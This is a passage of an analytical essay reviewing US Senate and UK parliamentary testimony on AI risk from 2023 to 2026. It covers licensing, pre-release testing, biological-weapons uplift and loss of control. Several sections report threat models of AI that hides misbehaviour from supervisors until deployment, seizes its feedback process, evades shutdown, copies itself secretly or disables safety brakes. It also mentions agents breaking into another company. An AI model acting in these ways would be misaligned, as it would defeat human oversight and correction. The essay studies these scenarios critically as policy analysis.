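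| Second | Hawley | Chips and Taiwan, low-paid workers in Kenya | Only in one answer by Amodei |
| Later | Blumenthal | A pause, rival countries, shutting systems down, reporting accidents | In part |
| Later | Hawley | What Congress should do now, payment for personal data | In the answers to the first question |
| Last | Blumenthal | Who should test models, openly released models | Yes, mainly misuse |

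Nobody followed up on Amodei's warning about biological risks in the first round. Asked about elections, Russell said that a system could read everything a person had ever posted, write disinformation tailored to that person, and do the same for a million people before lunch. Bengio pointed out that anyone could cheaply retrain a publicly released model to behave as a troll, and proposed that companies stop releasing large models publicly.

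Hawley established that Google had reportedly invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 percent. He asked what would happen if Google built Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, into its search engine. Amodei explained that Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles, which include not generating misinformation. Hawley asked whether the company also told Claude "not to help massive companies make a profit". This raises a serious question about alignment, because a system that does exactly what its owner intends is aligned with the owner. Hawley's point was that Google's idea of ethical behaviour might not suit the people using its search engine. Amodei could only answer that Anthropic was doing its best and that its methods were imperfect.

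Senator Marsha Blackburn raised concerns about songwriters and singers, as she had in May. She said the country singer Martina McBride had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman. Blackburn also asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no.

At the start of the second round, Blumenthal turned to "superhuman AI". He said he thought all the witnesses agreed that it was "perhaps just a couple of years away", but they had not agreed on that. Amodei had estimated two to three years for biological misuse, and in his reply he put truly autonomous models later, though perhaps not much later. Bengio answered that it could be a few years or a couple of decades. Russell had offered no date. Blumenthal seems to have combined Amodei's forecast for biological misuse with the near end of Bengio's range for superhuman AI.

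Amodei had described people making weapons with the help of AI. Blumenthal instead imagined an AI that would "on its own" develop a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or contaminate Washington's water supply. He asked whether defences were within human reach, and the witnesses answered that question. He did not ask why a machine would do any of these things.

Amodei said that without ways to measure the danger, any regulation would be "a rubber stamp", and that he worried about developing them in time. Bengio estimated that the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100". He called this his calculation but did not show it or give a starting probability. He also wanted several democracies to work on defences together, in case one of them stopped being democratic while it controlled a superhuman AI. Hawley had a similar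 fear about corporations but did not take up the point.

Russell preferred mathematical guarantees to best efforts. He recalled that nuclear engineers had tightened their standard from one major core accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 million because they had come to understand their materials and designs. AI researchers, he said, had hardly begun to do the same. He put spending on AGI start-ups at about $10 billion a month, around ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. Since no agency could match that, he wanted the threat of recall to push companies into spending on safety. He also suggested computers that refuse to run any program unless they can prove it safe. This would make it much harder for a rogue system to spread, but would require rebuilding most of computing.

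In his second turn, Hawley discussed chips and a Wall Street Journal article about workers in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT for an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. He called this "disgusting, immoral labor exploitation" and asked why the technology should not employ Americans at good wages. When he later asked what Congress should do right away, the witnesses again brought up agencies, recalls, research and tests.

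Blumenthal returned to loss of control by asking about "safety brakes", Microsoft's term for a way to shut a system down. He noted that Anthropic had tested Claude for self-replication. Amodei agreed that brakes were needed, because at least one model would probably pass its tests and then turn out to be unsafe. All three witnesses supported a duty to report accidents, like the one airlines have.

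The final exchange was about models that companies release for anyone to download. A company that runs its own model can watch how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do. Once the model is out, Amodei said, "It's entirely out of your hands." This loss of control would also make Russell's recall difficult. Amodei objected to where the trend was leading, not to the open models released so far, whose risks he thought were limited. Russell compared careless release to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label advising customers not to keep too much in one place.

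The two senators' press offices emphasized different parts of the hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, put elections first and rogue AI second, and left out Amodei's forecast about biological weapons. Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), highlighted the role of large companies, the supply chain and offshored jobs. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised a "substantive discussion of existential risks" in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) and chose quotations to match. Those quotations give no indication that senators asked nothing about existential risks in the first round.

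### Blumenthal on a pause

While replying to Hawley about American workers, Blumenthal said some experts had written that developers should pause, and added, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to the Gold Rush, when everyone was trying to reach the gold and few law enforcers were there to prevent crimes.

Blumenthal was predicting behaviour and did not argue that a pause would be a bad idea. His comparison slightly supports the case for one, since a lawless gold rush is a reason to bring in authorities who could halt the mining. Bengio and Russell had both signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, but Blumenthal did not ask them about it and moved on to which countries were competing with the United States.

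He was right on the narrow point, since no general pause followed. Individual companies have since shown that delay is possible. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei announced at the end of November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei also asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and for regulators to have the power to block a release. He had asked Blumenthal's subcommittee for much the same thing more than three years earlier.

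### Amodei's forecast and the later evidence

Two to three years from the hearing falls between July 2025 and July 2026. Near the end of the hearing, Amodei gave the dates as "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024", and said that without restraints on AI systems by then "we're going to have a really bad time". He was forecasting what AI would make possible if nobody restrained it, so the absence of a large attack does not refute him. An attack would have proved him right only if it could not have been carried out without AI.

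*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what AI does for beginners. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet without AI, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group the techniques. The tasks simulated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product.

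Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is one person and could easily be chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, and as a group they were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

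Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials. These results fit the suspicion that a lack of written knowledge was not the only thing holding beginners back. They are good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners "all the missing pieces".

The trial is weaker evidence about anything else. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It ended in August 2025, near the start of Amodei's window, and newer models may be more useful. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to look at. But the researchers also made the work easier than it would be in reality by supplying the laboratory and simplifying some tasks. Hong and colleagues caution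 against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' trade body, but the researchers registered the trial in advance and assessed the samples without knowing who had used AI.

The main evidence for 2026 is what Anthropic has published about its own models. With each release, the company publishes a system card that reports how it tested the model and what it concluded. In the 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help. It released the model under stricter safeguards. The 2026 cards use two thresholds: CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 for novel ones. NeuralTrust, a security company, explains CB-1 as meaningful help to people with a basic technical background.

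CB-1 is the threshold closer to what Amodei told the Senate. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, Anthropic treated the underlying model as having CB-1 capabilities, and it did the same for Claude Opus 5 in July. These decisions roughly fit the timing of Amodei's forecast but don't confirm it, because a company can treat a model as dangerous as a precaution, without having shown that a beginner could succeed. For Claude Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, Anthropic judged the help to people who otherwise lack the ability to be "limited", and said it was uncertain. Many of the tests on the 2025 card were knowledge questions and computer tasks, and strong results on such tests had not carried over to the laboratory in Hong and colleagues' trial.

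Anthropic has not said any model crosses CB-2. In June it called the judgement less clear than before and wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The threshold also changed during the year. It had referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, and now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the newest model fell short of CB-2, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what result would have counted as crossing it.

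Anthropic has a conflict of interest in judging its chief executive's forecast, because a finding of danger makes his testimony look better. Such a finding also has a downside for the company, because the public version of its newest model blocks most biology research tasks, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported. Those blocks also mean the model Anthropic tests for danger is not the product most people can use. The restraints Amodei asked for in 2023 partly exist, at least at his own company, so nobody has observed the unrestrained world he forecast.

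Amodei was probably too early about beginners, and the evidence about people with training is thin. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). It is unclear from this how far the scientists would have got, or how much of the work they could have done without Claude. Hong and colleagues' study probably did not cover people like them, because it deliberately excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques.

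## The Senate hearings of September 2023 and September 2024: Nvidia, Microsoft and former insiders

Seven weeks after Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified, Blumenthal and Hawley returned to the subcommittee with an outline for a law, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. They had released it the week before, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *Oversight of AI* (2023). On 12 September 2023 they put it to three witnesses: William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

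The framework would require licences for companies doing high-risk AI development and create an independent body to oversee them. It would also make companies liable for harms such as breaches of privacy, require them to disclose when they use AI, and restrict exports to adversaries. Blumenthal said there would certainly be regulation and that "The only question is, how soon and what?" He hoped for a law by the end of the year.

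### Dally's "science fiction" objection

Dally dismissed the risk of losing control of AI, which none of the six witnesses at the two earlier hearings had done. He noted that some people feared the most advanced models would become AGI that escaped human control, and said that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

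Dally's reason was that AI is a computer program limited by its training and inputs, so people will always decide how much power to give it. Blumenthal replied that science fiction "has a way of coming true". Dally said that a program only produces an output, which can do no harm unless someone connects it to something harmful. He would keep a person between that output and any critical system, such as a power grid.

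The argument is sound for a model that only prints text for a careful reader. But companies often have good commercial reasons to remove the person who checks a model's output. Dally had just mentioned autonomous vehicles, which would be of little use if somebody had to approve every turn. He also made his reassurance conditional on people being "thoughtful and measured", and the fifth step of the loss-of-control argument is a reason to doubt that competing companies will be. Most of those who worry about losing control of AI would accept that people could keep it, as Dally showed, but he did not show that people actually will.

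By September 2026, Hawley was investigating OpenAI over hundreds of AI agents that had worked together to break into another AI company, Hugging Face, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* in Hindustan Times. Evidently nobody was checking each output before it did harm, though this does not show that AGI would be uncontrollable.

Dally also said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since developers had published their algorithms and anyone could send AI software around the world at the press of a button. He later told Senator Ossoff that the parameters of even very large models would fit on a large USB drive. These points weaken his reassurance that humans "always decide", because if anyone can have the technology, those humans include the most reckless ones.

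Dally instead used the genie to argue that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development, so strict American rules would drive the work abroad. Nvidia had an obvious interest in this conclusion, because the Biden administration had begun to block sales of some high-performance chips to China the previous October. Dally could still be right that software moves easily between countries.

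Blumenthal did not press Dally. The senator had asked how to "counter the perception" as well as how to prevent the reality, and said the fear was widely shared "whether it's fact-based or not". Dally could therefore answer without considering whether a very capable system might mislead the person in the middle. Hawley then asked Smith about children who used Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

### Smith's brakes and licences

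Smith also mentioned science fiction, but he wanted to ensure that the threats people worried about "remain part of science fiction", which implies that they might not. He said, "Let's keep AI under the control of people".

Smith wanted safety brakes for AI that runs critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid or the water supply, and compared them to the circuit breaker in every home. A circuit breaker works partly because electricity cannot anticipate it. A similar brake would help with an AI system that malfunctions, but a system that plans might disable the brake before it could be used.

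He also called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios". Ossoff asked who would need the licence: the company that trains a model, the one that sells access to it, or the customer. Smith said it should mostly be a licence to deploy, and compared it to the certificate that Boeing needs before an airline can fly a new plane. Developers might also have to tell an authority when a training run began and ended. A licence to deploy would come too late to address the danger during training that Altman had conceded in May, but the notice would at least alert the authority to the training run.

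Smith also raised a difficulty for his own proposal. He imagined an academic who builds an open model that does four things well, compared with 10,000 for GPT-4. It would need fewer chips and less data, but someone might use it to create the next pandemic virus. A licensing rule limited to the largest models would miss it, and extending the rule to small models would burden many harmless projects.

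Hawley was more interested in what Microsoft would do without a law. He wanted Smith to raise the minimum age for Bing's chatbot from 13, and reminded him that the chatbot had urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Smith said Microsoft had fixed the problem by the next day, but he would not commit to a higher age. When Hawley asked why parents should trust the company, Smith said he was not asking for trust and added, "That's why you have a licensing obligation," but Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

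### Hartzog on half measures

Hartzog called transparency, efforts to reduce bias and ethical principles vital but "only half measures". He said the same of audits, assessments and certifications, because companies reduce them to box-checking and carry on as before. He wanted duties of loyalty and care towards the people whose data companies use, rules on how companies design AI systems, and bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing.

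Senator Hirono said she was not sure what "half measures" meant. Smith replied that the term still needed a definition, but that "we can all agree that half measures are not good enough". Hartzog later defined half measures as steps that are necessary but not sufficient, create the illusion that lawmakers have done enough, and leave the financial incentives unchanged.

His examples concerned surveillance and discrimination, and he did not discuss machines that resist correction. But his criticism also applies to the safety tests that Altman and Amodei had recommended. A test that a company can pass without becoming safer may mostly help the company. He also thought lawmakers should ask whether some systems "should exist at all". People debating licensing tend to skip that question because they assume somebody will get a licence.

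### The insiders' reply

The hearing of 17 September 2024 was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. Hawley said that the executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest in what they're saying". The new witnesses had worked at AI companies or, in one case, sat on the board of one.

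Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, served on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit from 2021 to 2023. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) said she would focus on the gap between discussion inside and outside the leading companies. In her oral testimony, she said the biggest gap concerned AGI. People outside often treated it as "either science fiction or marketing", but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were pursuing it as "an entirely serious goal". Many of their staff thought they might reach it in 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could take only one to three. Many of the same people believed success could, at worst, lead to "literal human extinction".

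This is good evidence against the theory that talk of AGI is only marketing, since employees would have little reason to keep up a sales pitch among themselves. It is much weaker evidence that AGI is near, because people who expect AGI are more likely to join a company trying to build it, and they may then reinforce each other's expectations. Toner said she did not know how long there was to prepare or how hard it would be to control such systems.

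William Saunders came closer to answering Dally's argument. He had spent three years at OpenAI on a team, later called Superalignment, that researched how people could understand and control AI systems. He explained that supervisors train a system by rewarding it when it appears to do the right thing, and that this is no longer enough once the system can manipulate its supervisors or "hide misbehavior until deployed". Dally had proposed keeping a person between a system's output and any harm, but this only helps if the person can recognise a bad output. Saunders said no one knew how to ensure that AGI would be safe, and that his old team no longer existed.

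He did not say why a system would want to hide anything, so the third step of the argument was missing again, and no senator asked him about it.

### What former staff could establish

Altman and Amodei had spoken with the authority of people running AI companies, but their warnings were mostly forecasts. Former employees can also report what they saw. According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, testified that for long periods security weaknesses would have let him or "hundreds of other employees" bypass the company's access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This is a specific claim about the past, made under oath, and OpenAI should have records that could confirm or refute it. It bears on catastrophic risk because a thief would not be bound by any safeguards OpenAI had promised. The senators did not ask when the weaknesses existed or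 whether the company had fixed them.

Saunders's estimate of when AGI might arrive deserves less deference, because he had not seen AGI at OpenAI and was extrapolating like everyone else. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) used OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and thought it plausible that someone could build such a system in as little as three years. He was impressed that OpenAI's newest model had won a gold medal in an international computer science competition, which he had trained for years at school to enter, after earlier failing to qualify.

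At the end of the hearing he estimated at least a 10 percent chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years, though he said it would probably take longer. That window runs to September 2027. The percentage makes his case easier to defend, because a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is a good reason to prepare even if most likely nothing happens by then. Blumenthal had already said that AGI was "very far from science fiction" and that "one to three years has been the latest prediction", presenting the early end of the insiders' range as the forecast.

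Some of Toner's evidence about particular events was second-hand. Citing public reports, she said that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. If so, Microsoft had skipped a voluntary check of the kind that Smith wanted the law to require. She also relied on public reports for complaints about a rushed launch after she had left OpenAI's board, and she told the senators that confidentiality obligations limited what she could add.

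Hawley read out Altman's assurance that OpenAI conducted extensive testing and brought in outside experts before any release, and asked Toner if this was accurate. She conceded that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but added, "The question is how much is enough?" An insider can say whether a company ran a test, and perhaps whether it was rushed, but whether the test was good enough depends on how dangerous the next model will be, which nobody has observed. When Hawley asked if OpenAI was doing enough, Toner said that she had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions of progress were right, and somewhat fewer if they were wrong.

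Blumenthal said that all four witnesses had left their companies over safety concerns, so the subcommittee did not hear from colleagues who had stayed and might disagree. But Saunders said OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, or lose their equity, so the silence of other former staff is poor evidence that they were content. Toner added that existing whistleblower laws might not protect people who reported dangerous practices, because many of those practices were legal. Former employees who testified in New York in 2026 faced some of the same questions about what they could prove.

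### Mitchell's and Harris's different priorities

Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, was more worried about what developers did not know about their existing models. She said they had no mature science of how training data affects a model's behaviour, and compared this to baking without knowing what an extra egg does to the cake. She wanted the government to fund that research and require companies to document their systems.

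When asked at the end about machines as smart as people, Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system. She thought the pursuit of AGI might be "inherently problematic" and that developers should build models for specific tasks, which are easier to analyse and control. This would go further than most of the safety proposals the subcommittee had heard. If developers followed her advice, nobody would be trying to build the general systems that the loss-of-control argument starts from. But she did not propose a way to make companies give up a goal they were spending billions of dollars on.

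David Evan Harris, who had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Meta, said that voluntary self-regulation did not work and that lobbyists in California had asked legislators to replace "shall" with "may" in draft laws. He also described an industry joke in which regulators are a bear that chases the companies and eats the slowest, so a company only needs to be a little better than the worst.

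Harris told the senators that the horses had not left the barn, contradicting Dally's claim that the genie was out of the bottle. *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, a CITP Blog post by an attendee, presents Harris's view as the witnesses' shared message. Both metaphors are partly right. Harris himself said of openly released models that "you never get them back", but a law can still affect models that nobody has built yet.

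Harris also argued that when AGI arrives might not matter much to the senators. He had attended conferences at Stuart Russell's lab with hundreds of people trying to stop AI "from eliminating our species", and found that they wanted almost the same policies as he did: liability, licensing, registration, and labels that show where content came from. The overlap is smaller than it sounds, though still a useful basis for a coalition. Labelling fake videos does nothing about a system that resists correction, and a licence could require very different tests depending on which danger the agency had in mind. By the end of his answer, Harris was describing superintelligence "being abused by bad actors", which is the misuse argument and leaves out Russell's main worry.

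Insider testimony is also limited because people inside a company see only part of it, and they may have new employers with interests of their own. Mitchell was speaking in a personal capacity, but she worked at Hugging Face, which hosts models for others to download. Harris said Hugging Face had left up copies of an image generator whose training data included images of child sexual abuse, and Mitchell said she had not known.

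### From a licence to a test

The framework still had no accompanying bill in September 2024, a year after Blumenthal had hoped for a law. He told Durbin that the bill's text would be available "very, very shortly". Hawley introduced a bill with Blumenthal on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would have the Secretary of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI systems.

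Developers would have to submit systems above a threshold of computing power for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would have 90 days to start the programme, and developers who did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*. PYMNTS (2025) quoted an Axios report that the programme would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control.

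Blumenthal's 2023 summary of the framework mentioned deepfakes, privacy and civil rights, but not loss of control. The bill gives more weight to loss of control, but its main requirement is testing, whereas the framework's was a licence. A duty to submit a model for testing is weaker than a licence unless somebody can refuse permission. The department would also send Congress detailed recommendations for federal oversight each year, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), so Congress could decide on further rules later. The threshold uses the measure that Altman called easiest in May 2023, and Smith's small university model would probably fall below it.

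The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and LegisLetter lists that referral as the latest action. Senator Blackburn, a member of the committee, became a co-sponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News wrote that her support might be enough to get the committee to consider the bill, though industry opposition could still stop it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on what was apparently the same bill.

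By then, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, hoped to make progress on a different bill, which Klobuchar was drafting about nuclear and biological threats, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper saw little sign that Congress would pass any law on AI models. The committee's senior Democrat has since announced her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The two people with the most influence over S. 2938 in committee are therefore both promoting other proposals.

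## Evidence to committees of the UK Parliament, 2023 to 2026

On 25 January 2023, nearly four months before Altman testified in Washington, two Oxford researchers told MPs that advanced AI could kill everyone. They were speaking at the first public session of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into the governance of AI. Michael Cohen was a doctoral candidate in engineering science. Maike Osborne, whom the transcript lists as Michael, was a professor of machine learning and had co-founded an AI company. The committee's timetable for the session, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), allotted them an hour together.

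### The dog and the bear

The MPs first asked about definitions, biased data and jobs. When Dawn Butler asked about bias, Osborne replied that clean data would not be enough, because AI meets "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want". She told the story of a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. The rescues became frequent because the dog was pushing children in. *Fellow in Engineering Science Professor Maike Osborne speaks*, from Exeter College, Oxford, mentions her "simple and amusing animal analogies". Cohen's analogies were the most important of the morning.

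Tracey Crouch asked about the risks that AI poses to its users and to people who encounter it in everyday life. Cohen said that superhuman AI carried a different class of risk: "it could kill everyone".

Cohen asked the committee to imagine training a dog with treats. The dog learns to do whatever gets it treats, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it no longer has to do what its owner wants. A bear trained with treats from a bag would probably take the bag by force. Cohen said developers train AI in a broadly similar way, by giving feedback on what it does. A weak system can get good feedback only by doing what they want. He said a system powerful enough to take over the feedback process would do that instead, because its algorithm would favour doing so. It would then use as much energy as it could to keep control, leaving none for people.

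This gives a reason for a machine to resist correction, which most of the Senate witnesses did not offer. The people who give the feedback can also withhold it, so they are an obstacle. Cohen's claim also goes further than Osborne's story. The Parisians could have solved their problem by rewarding something other than rescues. On Cohen's view, describing the goal more carefully would not help, because a bear that can take the bag will do so whatever the trainer meant to reward.

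The weakest part of the analogy is that a bear already wants food before its training starts. A system trained with feedback might come to want the feedback itself, or it might only acquire the habits that the feedback reinforced, as a well-trained dog may go on sitting when nobody has a treat. Cohen assumed that the system would want the feedback. He also did not explain the end of his argument, and nobody asked him to. Presumably a system that wants to be certain of its reward can always use more resources to make itself a little safer.

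Crouch said Cohen had implied that nothing could be done. Cohen disagreed, saying that systems that only make predictions would not behave like the bear, and that a system that imitates a person would be no more likely to take over the world than that person. (The transcript has him talking about training "a human to imitate AI", which must be backwards.) He wanted rules for "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world" and thought most of AI's economic value lay in other kinds of systems. Such rules would spare lawmakers having to define AI. Regulators would examine the design of the training algorithm, since nobody can read the finished model.

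The proposal is attractive because it bans so little, but the boundary may be hard to maintain. Chatbot developers were already combining imitation with training on feedback, and a company that wants to sell an assistant able to run a long project has a strong incentive to build a system that plans.

### The members' objections

Stephen Metcalfe asked, "surely we can just pull the plug?" Cohen agreed that this would work today, but said that a system much smarter than people would avoid raising alarm while they could still switch it off, and might first secretly copy its code to another machine. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic, said "Let's not go down that rabbit hole too much", and asked whether regulators could at least check that a system's behaviour was repeatable. Cohen replied that a batch of tests would not help much against something truly catastrophic. This follows from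 his earlier point, since a system that hides its plans would pass the tests. The same objection applies to the pre-release tests that Altman and Amodei later recommended to the Senate.

Aaron Bell had noticed the words "catastrophic" and "existential risk" in the written evidence, and compared the fear to the old worry that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe. Cohen said that the two worries looked similar at first, but that academics had examined the accelerator and found no cause for concern, whereas the AI worry held up under closer examination. This is a rather weak answer to a sceptic, since many academics had examined the AI worry and dismissed it. Cohen was more convincing when Bell asked whether the complexity of the natural world might set a limit. He replied that people had denied that heavy machines could fly while birds flew around them, and that there was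 no reason to think humans were "the pinnacle of intelligence".

Bell then doubted that regulation could work, since it would have to be global and nobody would need to obey it. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that actually kills everyone, and argued that no country would race to press it if they all understood this. The argument depends on that shared understanding. A government that thinks the button will probably deliver dominance, but might kill everyone, could still decide to race.

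Osborne thought the "bleak scenario" was realistic. Osborne said that AI was an attempt to bottle what had allowed humans to change the face of the earth, so it would pose as much risk to people as people had posed to the dodo. The comparison illustrates the danger but doesn't explain how it would arise, so it depends on Cohen's mechanism.

Osborne also made the comparison with nuclear weapons that newspapers focused on, and offered it as a source of hope. Osborne said countries had been "pretty good" at regulating nuclear weapons for several decades, and that if everyone came to see advanced AI as comparably dangerous, "perhaps we could arrive at similar frameworks". The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told* left out the condition and quoted Osborne as saying, "AI is as comparable a danger as nuclear weapons", a sentence that does not appear in the transcript.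 It also attributed to Osborne a remark of Cohen's about machines outfoxing people geopolitically. Indy100's *Expert makes terrifying prediction on how AI could end human species* attributed Osborne's remarks about the dodo and nuclear weapons to Cohen.

Neither witness claimed to know when the danger would arrive. Cohen thought there was a small chance of "something like this" within five years and some chance that it would take more than 60. He had told Crouch that uncertainty was a reason to prepare for an early date, because if the technology came soon and nobody was ready, "we are out of luck".

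Katherine Fletcher, a biologist, said that human beings regulate one another partly by competing for resources, whereas AI does not worry about its electricity supply or its rusting pipes. She asked whether regulators could build in a dependence on such resources. Cohen said that a sufficiently advanced system would start to worry about electrical failures by itself, because a failure would stop it from achieving its goals. Fletcher had proposed the worry as a safeguard, but in Cohen's argument it is a source of the danger, since a system that cares about its power supply has a reason to stop people from cutting it off. Fletcher then suggested telling the system that it was "beholden to a higher master", but Cohen doubted that anyone could write such a rule.

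The MPs asked Cohen about the off switch, the limits of machine intelligence and the prospects for a treaty, and he tried to answer each time. Senators later heard Russell and Saunders but asked neither of them why a machine would resist being switched off. The MPs questioned by theme, which probably explains some of the difference. Crouch could stay on the subject until Cohen had explained his mechanism, and Bell, who followed her, could start from there. Greg Clark, the chair, kept his colleagues to a planned order even when several wanted to interrupt.

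But the committee had advantages unrelated to its format, because it had only two witnesses to question and one of them specialised in this argument. The format also did not stop Metcalfe from closing the subject when it bored or annoyed him.

### What the committees made of it

The inquiry went on for more than a year. By 8 November 2023, when the MPs questioned the Prime Minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit, the committee's numbered questions had reached 755. The committee, by then called the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), in August. The report listed twelve challenges for AI governance, including existential risk. The warning therefore appeared in a parliamentary report seven months after the committee heard it, though its inclusion in the list reveals little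 about how concerned the MPs were.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, on 28 May 2024, just before a general election. The MPs gave qualified approval to the existing approach, in which each regulator deals with AI in its own sector, according to the committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

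Osborne had recommended something close to this in the inquiry's first few minutes, saying that governance should take each application on its merits. Cohen's proposal was different in kind, because sectoral regulation, like Montgomery's rules for uses, does not cover a system that nobody has yet put to use. The two witnesses had agreed about the danger, and Osborne had endorsed everything Cohen said, but a committee could follow Osborne's advice on regulation without solving the problem Cohen raised.

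The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) on 2 February. The committee thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It wanted the government to do more to seize the opportunities of AI and deal with near-term risks to security and society. Otherwise, it warned, the UK would fall behind its competitors and come to depend on foreign companies for a critical technology. The committee also saw a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, which Marcus had described to the Senate in May 2023.

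The peers' claim was about priorities, and it could be right even if every step of Cohen's argument holds. A government has limited staff and attention, and there is a strong case for spending both on harms that are already happening. That case is weaker if preparation takes a long time. In answer to Crouch, Cohen said that a country should start preparing for superhuman AI before knowing when it will arrive, and dealing with near-term risks first tends to postpone that work.

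Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, opened a Lords debate on the report on 21 November 2024, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). The report had been published nearly ten months earlier.

### The human rights inquiry

In the next major inquiry, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each House, asked what regulation might be necessary to protect human rights as people develop and use AI. It took written evidence until 5 September 2025, according to the UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*.

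One witness told the committee that the government's public position on AI was "uncritical and deregulatory" and that its plan for AI did not mention human rights, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The UK Parliament record of the chair's introduction shows that the second public session was devoted to liability and accountability. The third was about building in safety from the start. The chair explained that members had "heard a lot about the dangers and the worries" and now wanted some solutions, according to UK Parliament.

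Existential risk came up at the last session, on 25 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* listed it among the subjects that members raised with Meta, Microsoft and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, along with misinformation, accountability, child safety and Britain's AI sovereignty. The magazine's account of the companies' evidence is mostly about fragmented regulation, which both companies disliked. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) has 13 numbered questions for the minister. A committee that questions by theme can cover a subject as briefly as a senator limited to seven minutes when it has this many themes to get through.

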